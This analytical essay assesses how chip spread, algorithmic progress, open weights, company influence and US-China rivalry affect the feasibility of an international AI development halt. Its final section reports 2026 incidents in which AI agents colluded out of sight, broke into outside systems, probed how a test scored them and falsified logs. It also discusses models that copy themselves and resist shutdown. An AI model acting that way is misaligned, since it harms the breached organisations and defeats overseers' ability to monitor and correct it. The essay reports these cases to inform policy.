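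Some long-term forecasts are safer than others, though. It can be easier to predict that an option will stay closed than that one will open. Nobody knows what China's AI policy will be in 2040, but if thousands of people download a model's weights in 2027, copies will almost certainly still exist in 2040.

### Drift, one-way steps and hardened limits

A halt can become less feasible through drift, as soft constraints slowly get worse without any decisive event. More companies build their business plans around better models, more chips end up in more countries, and relations between the two leading powers worsen. Each year's change is small, and governments could reverse much of it, though that might take as long as the drift did.

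A one-way step is an event that nobody can undo, such as the publication of a model's weights. It happens on a particular date, even if nobody notices its importance at the time. It also takes far fewer people than drift, which results from the actions of millions of users, investors and officials. A single company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

A soft constraint can also harden until it is practically unmovable. Gilabert's example is the moderate scarcity of resources that John Rawls's principles of justice assume. Scarcity is a soft constraint, since it was extreme in some periods of history and could become so again. But for a modern society planning for the foreseeable future, it works "for all practical purposes" as a hard one. The economy's reliance on AI progress could harden in the same way if pension funds, armies and software companies all came to depend on next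 year's models being better than this year's. A government planning for the next five years might then have to treat that reliance as fixed, even though no law of nature would prevent a halt.

A political constraint can grow stronger without becoming absolute. Jewell and Cherp report in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* that most countries that introduced nuclear power had stable governments and economies worth more than $50 billion. Pakistan built a nuclear plant when its economy was worth $13 billion, not long after a violent change of regime, because India's bomb programme gave it an extremely strong motive. They say such cases are rare, but a frightened government might still act on AI in ways no one would expect from its past behaviour.

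A policy becomes harder to reverse when the groups that benefit from it press to keep and extend it. This can strengthen support for clean energy, but it also keeps fossil fuel subsidies in place long after they have stopped achieving their original goals. In AI, companies that profit from unrestricted development will defend it. But a monitoring system would give inspectors and equipment suppliers an interest in keeping it, so starting one early might help preserve the option to halt.

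### The worked example over time

In the invented example, the chance that both governments decide on a halt was 0.2, the chance that they carry it out was 0.5, and the chance that it then works was 0.6. These numbers only illustrate how the parts combine. Over ten years, governments could grow more worried about AI while a halt becomes harder to enforce.

| When | Both decide on a halt | They carry it out | It works | Chance of a halt | Chance if both try |
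|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| After five years | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| After ten years | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.075 |

Over the ten years, governments become twice as willing to halt AI development, but the chance that a halt would work falls to a quarter of what it was, so the overall chance of a successful halt falls by half. After five years the overall chance is unchanged, and a forecaster who looked only at that number would see nothing wrong.

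The last column is a better measure of the option to halt, because it does not depend on whether governments want a halt now. The option shrinks by a third after five years and by three quarters after ten. By then, willingness would have to reach 0.8 to bring the overall chance back to 0.06, and even if both governments were certain to try, the chance would be only 0.075.

The example assumes the two trends are independent, but they probably are not. The advances that frighten governments may also make a halt harder to enforce, and governments that expect a halt to fail have less reason to choose one, so the rise to 0.4 seems too large. But better monitoring would raise the chance that a halt works, and practice with smaller agreements would raise the chance that governments carry it out.

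It also matters why the chance that a halt works fell to 0.15. If chips had spread to places nobody monitors, governments could recover part of the loss by finding them, but they could recover very little if someone had published a dangerous model that runs on a few chips.

### Whether there is a point of no return

The date on which the option is lost depends on the cut-off chosen. If the cut-off is a 10% chance of success when both governments try, the option is lost in the example some time between the fifth and tenth years, but nothing special happens on the day the chance falls from 10.1% to 9.9%.

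Gilabert advises against a fixed cut-off, which also hides comparisons people need to make a choice. With a 10% cut-off, a fall from 30% to 11% would count as no loss, and so would a fall from 9% to 1%. A government that believed it had passed the point of no return might also stop trying while it still had a 7% chance worth protecting. Gilabert does allow cut-offs for a particular purpose. An official with a small budget might reasonably decide not to plan for anything below 5%, but that decision would reflect the limited budget and would not show that the option is gone.

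Barnett also says there are no clear points of no return, but for a different reason. Nobody knows how widely chips would have to spread to make a halt unworkable, or how to tell whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, and nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do. He thinks governments may learn that they have crossed a threshold only after crossing it. So Barnett's thresholds may exist even if nobody can locate them in advance, whereas Gilabert's argument implies that a gradual loss need not involve a threshold.

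If a halt could become infeasible suddenly, at a threshold governments cannot see in advance, they should stay well short of it, which is roughly the conservative approach Barnett recommends. If a halt only becomes gradually harder, they should weigh each year's loss against what it would take to prevent it, and some losses may not be worth preventing. The case for staying well short is strongest for irreversible steps, because crossing the threshold once is enough to lose the option.

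"Point of no return" has a precise meaning when it refers to a one-way step, as long as people say what they can't return to. After a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can return to a world in which only the company has them. Publishing the weights does not prevent governments from stopping the training of larger models.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists fifteen pathways, ten technical and five political, by which governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, could greatly help build a model that would, or could be modified to do either.

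| Barnett's rating | Technical pathways | Political pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | AI companies gain influence; states refuse international verification; deterrence and enforcement are too weak |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new chip production; developers train models across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Society depends on AI and the public supports it; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
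| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need much less training compute; a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; someone releases a model that can survive without human help | None |

Only one of the ten technical pathways is reversible on this rating, compared with three of the five political ones. This broadly fits the distinction between hard and soft constraints, because people could change most of the political limits. But an irreversible change is not always a hard constraint, since people may still be able to get the outcome they want without restoring the earlier situation. Nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, but governments could lower the compute threshold and monitor smaller clusters. That would be more intrusive and more expensive, and at some point it would stop working.

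A reversible obstacle, such as a refusal of inspections, can also be decisive while it lasts.

Barnett also records which pathways could directly cause others. In his table, eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly lead to the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he rates almost impossible to reverse. One of the eight is the refusal of verification, which he rates reversible. So the two governments could refuse inspections for five years, then agree to them, and find that a laboratory had trained such a model in the meantime.

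The ratings are the judgements of one researcher at MIRI, which wants a halt. The totals also depend on how he divides the pathways. Three of the five in the bottom row concern much the same kind of model, first when a developer creates it, then when someone releases it, and finally when someone releases a version that can keep itself running. Counting them as one would leave three of eight technical pathways almost impossible to reverse, instead of five of ten. Anyone who doubts that either power would ever admit foreign inspectors to its military data centres will also find "reversible" too optimistic for that pathway.

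### A measured case: the 1.5°C goal

Nobody has measured how the feasibility of halting AI development has changed over time. Climate researchers have come closer to doing this for the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Existing power plants, factories and vehicles will emit carbon dioxide for decades if their owners keep running them, and researchers call these future emissions "committed emissions".

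Climate scientists estimated in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* that warming had a 64% chance of peaking below 1.5°C if, from the end of 2018, owners phased out carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life. Waiting until 2030 to start would make this considerably less likely, even if owners then retired the equipment faster.

Others were more pessimistic. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, also started from the fossil fuel equipment that existed in 2018. Trout, Muttitt and colleagues, in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, counted the oil fields, gas fields and coal mines that companies had opened or were building. These researchers made different assumptions and counted different things, but the range of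 their conclusions shows how hard it is to tell whether an option is still open, even with good data.

Committed emissions are also a soft constraint, since owners can close plants early. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* estimates that completing every proposed coal plant would add 3.6 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, while the coal sector needed to cut 2.1 billion tonnes to meet governments' pledges for that year. Cancelling only the projects that had not yet reached construction, and so had no workers or customers to defend them, would have saved roughly the 2.1 billion.

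In 2019, Jewell and Cherp asked whether governments could carry out the policies needed to keep warming below 1.5°C. They compared each policy's cost to the people who would have to adopt it with those people's capacity to bear it. The governments that had pledged to give up coal were mostly rich ones with plants more than 35 years old, and their pledges covered less than 1% of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants. China's plants averaged 12 years old and supplied about 70% of its electricity. Jewell and Cherp expected measures already in wide use, such as renewable energy, to become feasible in most countries eventually, but almost certainly too late to meet the 1.5°C goal. As in the invented example, the goal was becoming unreachable even though the politics was getting easier.

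The 64% estimate is comparable to the 0.6 in that example, because it assumes that people carry out the programme. Jewell and Cherp studied whether people would do so, but did not estimate a probability. They think political feasibility is most useful for comparing pathways.

By 2025, human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C, and Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) projects that warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years. To stay within that limit, the world could emit only 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026, according to CarbonCopy's *Scientists Warn 1.5°C Threshold Could Be Breached in Four Years*. In less than a decade, the goal went from having better than even odds under an ambitious programme to being nearly out of reach, and it is hard to name the year it became infeasible.

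Climate targets are an imperfect comparison for AI. Emissions add up, so scientists can calculate how much of the carbon budget is left, but nobody has a similar budget for unmonitored chips or published training methods. If the world misses the 1.5°C goal, it can still aim for 1.6°C with the same policies. If the purpose of a halt is to prevent one kind of model from ever existing, there may be no next-best goal. A late halt could still prevent the training of stronger models, but the dangerous one would already exist.

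## How chips, algorithms and copied models limit a halt

A halt that relies on compute thresholds works only while training a dangerous model takes more chips than anyone could hide. The ten technical pathways on Barnett's list are ways this could stop being true. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much more worrying for some pathways than for others, and some of it favours a halt.

### Where the chips are

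To enforce a halt, governments would have to know where almost all AI chips are, and each would have to convince its rivals that it had declared its own. Most AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries and companies. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

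The largest sites are also getting bigger and easier to spot. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the biggest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) as of November 2026. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI finds these sites using satellite images and public permits, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it had covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Governments have better satellites and can demand records, so they could presumably find more.

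But these are shares, and Barnett's concern is the absolute number of untracked chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a constant share of that computing power went missing, the missing amount would grow at the same rate.

Large numbers of chips can go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. One of its two methods added up the chips that indictments and press reports allege smugglers diverted from legitimate buyers, then scaled up the total for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The other used the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market and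 the size of their deals, which gave about 700,000. The combined 90% range is wide, at 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.

Trade statistics fit this picture. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, documented much less. It identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total, and said this almost certainly understated the true volume.

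At the chip speed the MIRI draft assumes, 1% of the smuggled chips, gathered in one cluster, could pass the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days. These chips are hidden from Washington but not necessarily from Beijing. Selling them is legal inside China, and a Chinese government that had agreed to a halt could search for them. Smuggling would still make a halt harder for the United States to check, because American officials could not work out China's chip holdings from sales records and would have to inspect or take China's word.

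Chips also spread legally. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a January 2026 rule that lets American companies sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Barnett says the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an earlier analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank, named Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute. Barnett adds that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips, so serious talk of a halt could make one harder to enforce.

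### Who can make new chips

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. A handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and a few suppliers provide the machines and specialised memory those factories need. A way of making AI chips without such factories would make new chips harder to track, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

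China is the country most likely to build a separate supply of AI chips, but it is far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips will probably trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030. Inspectors who watched a few factories would therefore see nearly all new supply for the rest of this decade.

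*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, disputes the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It argues that demand for AI makes controls hard to enforce, that developers increasingly improve models through better methods instead of more computing power, and that countries gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as from having the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive open model despite the export controls. It instead recommends combining compute thresholds, limits on what people may do with a model, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

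The comment is about one country trying to hold back a rival, and only part of it applies to a halt. Enforcement should be easier when both governments want to find the chips. How well a country spreads AI through its economy has little to do with whether anyone trains a more capable model. But the point about better methods applies in full, and those methods are the most serious technical problem for a long halt.

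### Telling training from ordinary use

Once chips are in monitored data centres, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers describes a classifier that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. But Barnett thinks monitoring tools in general still have to get past the prototype stage before they could withstand a determined state. Even a suspicion that a rival could fool the monitors might lead states to demand to see everything that runs on each other's chips, or to switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would also end the use of existing models, which the draft treaty tries to protect.

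### How fast better methods lower the compute needed

Even if governments found every large cluster, algorithmic progress would weaken a fixed compute threshold each year. Estimates of how fast it lowers the compute needed vary enormously:

- The threefold yearly fall used in the MIRI draft comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold.
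- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the full range of estimates at 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and offers a best guess of about tenfold with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a thousandfold in ln 1000 ÷ ln r years. The last column of the table gives the compute needed today to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP carried out two years from now.

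| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a thousandfold fall | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 3.9 years | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | 3 years | 10²⁶ |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. Nobody knows the real figure. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would start with a thousandfold safety margin, which would run out after 6.3 years at the slowest rate in the table and 1.7 years at the fastest. At tenfold a year, it would run out after three years. Two years later, training the model would take only 10²² FLOP, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can reach in about a week.

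Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they would have to monitor more compute over time, or a large amount from the start. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could ever train a dangerous model.

The rates in the table come from years when researchers published freely and companies spent more on training each year. The draft treaty would restrict that research, so progress during a halt should be slower, but nobody has measured by how much. Until a halt begins, the compute used to train the largest models also keeps growing, about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The first dangerous model would therefore probably come from a huge training run that few companies could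 afford, and algorithmic progress would determine how soon others could reproduce the model.

### Why the estimates differ

The sixfold estimate depends heavily on a few data points. Ho and colleagues scored each model's capability from its results on standard tests and assumed that the score C follows C = k ln F + b, where F is the training compute. Here k measures how much the score rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, and got 0.168 on average. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. At a constant score, that lets ln F fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which cuts the compute needed by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

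The estimate changes sharply with k. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold yearly fall in compute, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Allowing for statistical error, their estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

Aaron Scher estimated the 60-fold figure from past models, without assuming such a formula. For each level of capability, he took each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and drew a line through these models over time. Averaging the slopes of the lines, with weights he chose by judgement, gives 60-fold, while the median slope gives 16-fold. His forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

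Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an existing capability, and included post-training, while the older threefold estimate covers mainly pre-training. Catching up is easier partly because developers can use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train.

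Which rate of progress matters for a halt depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If one does, the catch-up rate is the one that matters. If governments stop before anyone has trained one, there is no stronger model to copy, and a hidden laboratory would have to discover the missing improvements itself. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate, so it may be closer to what such a laboratory could achieve, although secrecy would also leave the laboratory with fewer colleagues and chips.

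Some algorithmic improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 72% of the measured gains to the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the same pattern holds at 10²³, the gain would be roughly 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI points out that this extrapolates the results across five powers of ten. If large runs do benefit most, a cap on training would slow progress as well as limit the size of models. But the draft's cap of 10²⁴ is high enough that much of the benefit would remain.

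### Training across many small sites

Compute thresholds also assume that a large training run needs a large cluster, which inspectors can find. In distributed training, developers split a run among many separate sites linked by a network such as the internet. This used to be impractical because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training worked with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Nobody knows yet whether such methods can keep up with frontier training, but the paper warns that if they continue to improve, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect large runs.

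Robi Rahman of MIRI used published experiments to simulate training distributed across sites too small for regulators to track. According to MIRI, he found that such a run could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. Exceeding the highest threshold in current regulation, 10²⁶ FLOP, would take less than $4 billion of hardware, a cost MIRI describes as unappealing but not prohibitive.

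At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that $4 billion would buy about 8,000 clusters of that size. A criminal group or a small company could not afford them. A large state could, but it would also have to buy, power and staff thousands of sites without anyone revealing them. However, the draft's ban starts at a hundredth of that compute, so evading it would cost less, and every gain in algorithmic efficiency further reduces the cost of a given capability.

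Mueller, a sceptic quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all computing infrastructure. This seems overstated as an objection to a halt, which would cover only specialised chips in clusters above a set size. The objection would be much stronger if ordinary computers were enough to train dangerous models.

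### New kinds of AI and bans on research

A training threshold also fails if models can gain capability by means other than training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better when they run for longer. Barnett calls this inference scaling, and he thinks governments would have to monitor the use of models if it could make a permitted model dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while basic computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. However, inference scaling may itself require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. A new kind of AI that needs far less training compute would be a worse problem, but it remains speculative.

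Governments could try to slow all of this by restricting research, and Barnett thinks they would have to for a halt to last more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others would probably notice if a government gathered these researchers in a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that do not cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified laboratories. Leading companies and smaller groups also still publish their work on efficient distributed training.

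### Models that nobody can take back

Thresholds do little to restrict a model that already exists. Training takes many thousands of chips because the model has to process trillions of words, and for every batch the chips must calculate forwards and backwards through its weights. To answer a question, the model processes only the words of the question and the answer, and the number of chips needed to run it depends mostly on the memory needed to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one terabyte of weights in a top open model would fit on 13 of them. A cluster of 16, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would have a little memory left over for working space.

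Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove it had done so. Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, each holding part or all of the weights, and regularly save backups. A company could keep one of these copies, or an outsider could have stolen one before inspectors arrived. Even tamper-proof records of the whole training run would not rule out a copy, since someone with physical access might recover the weights from the hardware's electrical signals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The safest assumption is that once a state knows its rival has trained such a model, it will keep believing the rival has a copy.

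Companies that publish their models' weights make a halt harder, and open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the gap at four months since January 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025. If that pattern continued and no government intervened, the public could download a model comparable to a dangerous closed one within months of the closed model's release. The widening gap helps a halt slightly, but another month or two would do little for governments that need years to negotiate a treaty.

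The most extreme case on Barnett's list is a dangerous model that can acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. He cites a RAND report on drastic countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and notes that even these might fail because some data centres have shielding. He describes such a model as a future possibility, and not every system able to copy itself would be dangerous.

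### AI systems that do AI research

A model able to do AI research would weaken most of the other limits. Restrictions on human researchers would matter much less, because new methods could come from running models that the treaty allows. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, considers a loop in which AI improves its own software and so becomes better at AI research. If such a loop is possible, hardware limits would no longer prevent very rapid progress.

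Companies report that some of this work has begun. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work. Writing code and leading supervised projects are also far from a loop that runs without people.

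Whether the loop would speed up or die out depends on how much software improves when research effort grows, which researchers express as a single number. Each round of improvement makes the next one larger if the number is above 1 and smaller if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI, which also notes that many of them assume software improves only threefold a year. A faster rate would make a runaway loop more likely.

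The main evidence against a fast loop is that major algorithmic advances seem to need large experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago researcher describes his team's review of past advances and its own small tests. The team found that the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm, and that developers could not simply scale them up from small versions. Epoch AI considers this kind of argument suggestive but the data behind it shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find a way around the limit.

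Under the draft treaty, automated researchers could propose any number of new methods but test them only in small runs. If the Chicago team is right, this cap would slow them considerably. If not, dangerous progress could continue on the same chips that companies use to serve their customers.

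## How money, rivalry and public opinion limit a halt

Even if inspectors could find every chip and recognise every training run, a halt would still require governments to want one and to trust each other enough to keep it. Most of the obstacles are soft constraints. The refusal of international checks is central among the five political pathways on Barnett's list. In his table of how the pathways interact, company influence, weak enforcement and changes in world politics all worsen that refusal, and society's dependence on AI worsens company influence.

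Financial pressures against a halt have grown every year since 2023, but some others eased in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems and OpenAI twice paused training.

### Investment and dependence

Barnett expects the most visible costs of restraint to grow as companies, armies and households build AI into their routines. But the proposed halt lets people keep the models they already have, so a hospital that uses a current model to read scans would lose nothing on the first day. People who have already paid for improvements that have not arrived would lose the most.

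Investment is the clearest example of how money limits a halt. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). This spending covers buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment, and not all of it is for AI. But Barnett notes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI capabilities will keep improving.

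This equipment would keep some of its value during a halt, because its owners could still use the chips to run existing models. How much they would lose depends on how much customers would pay for models that no longer improve. Nobody knows how large the loss would be, and the companies have an interest in overstating it.

Businesses are adopting AI faster than they are profiting from it. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, reports in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Most companies therefore could not yet say that a halt would hurt their profits, which suggests that they do not yet depend heavily on AI. But investors need either many more customers or much better models to earn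 back what they have spent, and a halt would rule out the better models.

Some supporters of an early halt argue that the cost of stopping rises every year until no politician could accept it. This is plausible for the part of the cost that comes from expected progress, but expectations can also collapse. If AI share prices fell sharply and companies cancelled data centres, a government that wanted a halt would face smaller compensation claims and fewer angry investors. Whether governments accept the cost also depends on how much danger they see, which may grow faster than the cost.

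### Company influence

Each year AI companies have more to lose from a halt and more money to spend opposing one. Barnett argues that their leaders got there partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from building it. He expects them to lobby against a halt as they already lobby against milder regulation. They could also use their own systems to persuade the public. He mentions one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

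The companies also have direct access to the president. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). The accord is one page long, and Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing", according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. So the companies that a halt would affect most agreed their own obligations with the official best placed to propose one.

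Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to get regulations that keep competitors out. If he is right, the leading companies have mixed interests in a halt. They would lose the profits of future models, but they could keep selling the best existing ones without fear of a newcomer overtaking them. A company in fifth place would have much more reason to resist a halt.

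### Public opinion

Barnett thinks public opinion could move either way. People may support continued development because AI cures a disease, does dangerous work or keeps them company, or because companies promise that it soon will. They may turn against AI if it takes their jobs or if criminals use it to harm them.

Some politicians now openly call for a halt. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and said that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. She is one of 435 House members, and her party does not hold the presidency. Republicans lost ground in that month's midterm elections, but this is weak evidence of public opinion on AI. The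 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst who mentions the losses in connection with farm states and trade.

Polls could give a better measure, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Someone could consistently answer yes to "Should AI companies slow down?" and no to "Should the government ban training of more capable models, even if your pension falls in value and China might cheat?" Only the second question mentions drawbacks and describes the choice a government would face. Polls are also weak evidence of how many people would change their vote over the issue, which is what an elected politician most needs to know.

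### Why rivals refuse inspections

The United States and China would each have to let the other check sites it would rather keep secret, including military data centres. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept this today but might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Satellite images and records of power use and chip sales could replace some visits, so a state that turned away foreign inspectors could still agree to a weaker form of verification, though its rival would be less certain that it was complying.

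Governments can also respond to dangerous AI by speeding up development instead of halting it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could make the same argument about OpenAI's agents.

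The dispute over chips adds to the distrust. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a republished news report, says exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures.

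These rules have mixed effects on the prospects for a future halt. They slow the spread of chips to more countries, so there would be fewer to track later. But they also give China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence because it was building its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind.

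### Enforcement, third countries and war

A halt also needs governments that will act against a violator. Barnett worries that leaders might be unwilling to threaten sanctions or, in the extreme case, military strikes. But he adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably be frightened enough to punish foreign ones. If so, enforcement is weak largely because concern is weak, and it would improve as concern grew. There is little sign yet of concern or willingness to enforce in Washington, where Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

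The United States and China still lead AI development, so a halt could start with the two of them and spread to their allies. That gets harder if more countries run frontier projects or if allies stop following. The Netherlands shows how an ally can resist. Its company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Dutch government has a say over one of the easiest points at which to limit the supply of new chips. According to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Dutch foreign minister in November 2026 opposed an American bill to tighten limits on sales of such equipment to China, and said that export controls were for his own country to decide. But he and his Chinese counterpart jointly supported international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations.

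A war between the United States and China would be the worst case, because it would end the contacts a halt needs and give both sides a military reason to build stronger systems. Barnett thinks rebuilding those contacts would be extraordinarily difficult even if leaders on both sides had come to see AI as a threat to human existence.

That danger looked smaller in late 2026 than it had for some time. Trump and Xi met three times that year and expected to meet again in December, and they had extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. But the improvement depends heavily on the two men. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge."

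### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scoring them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

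Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly.

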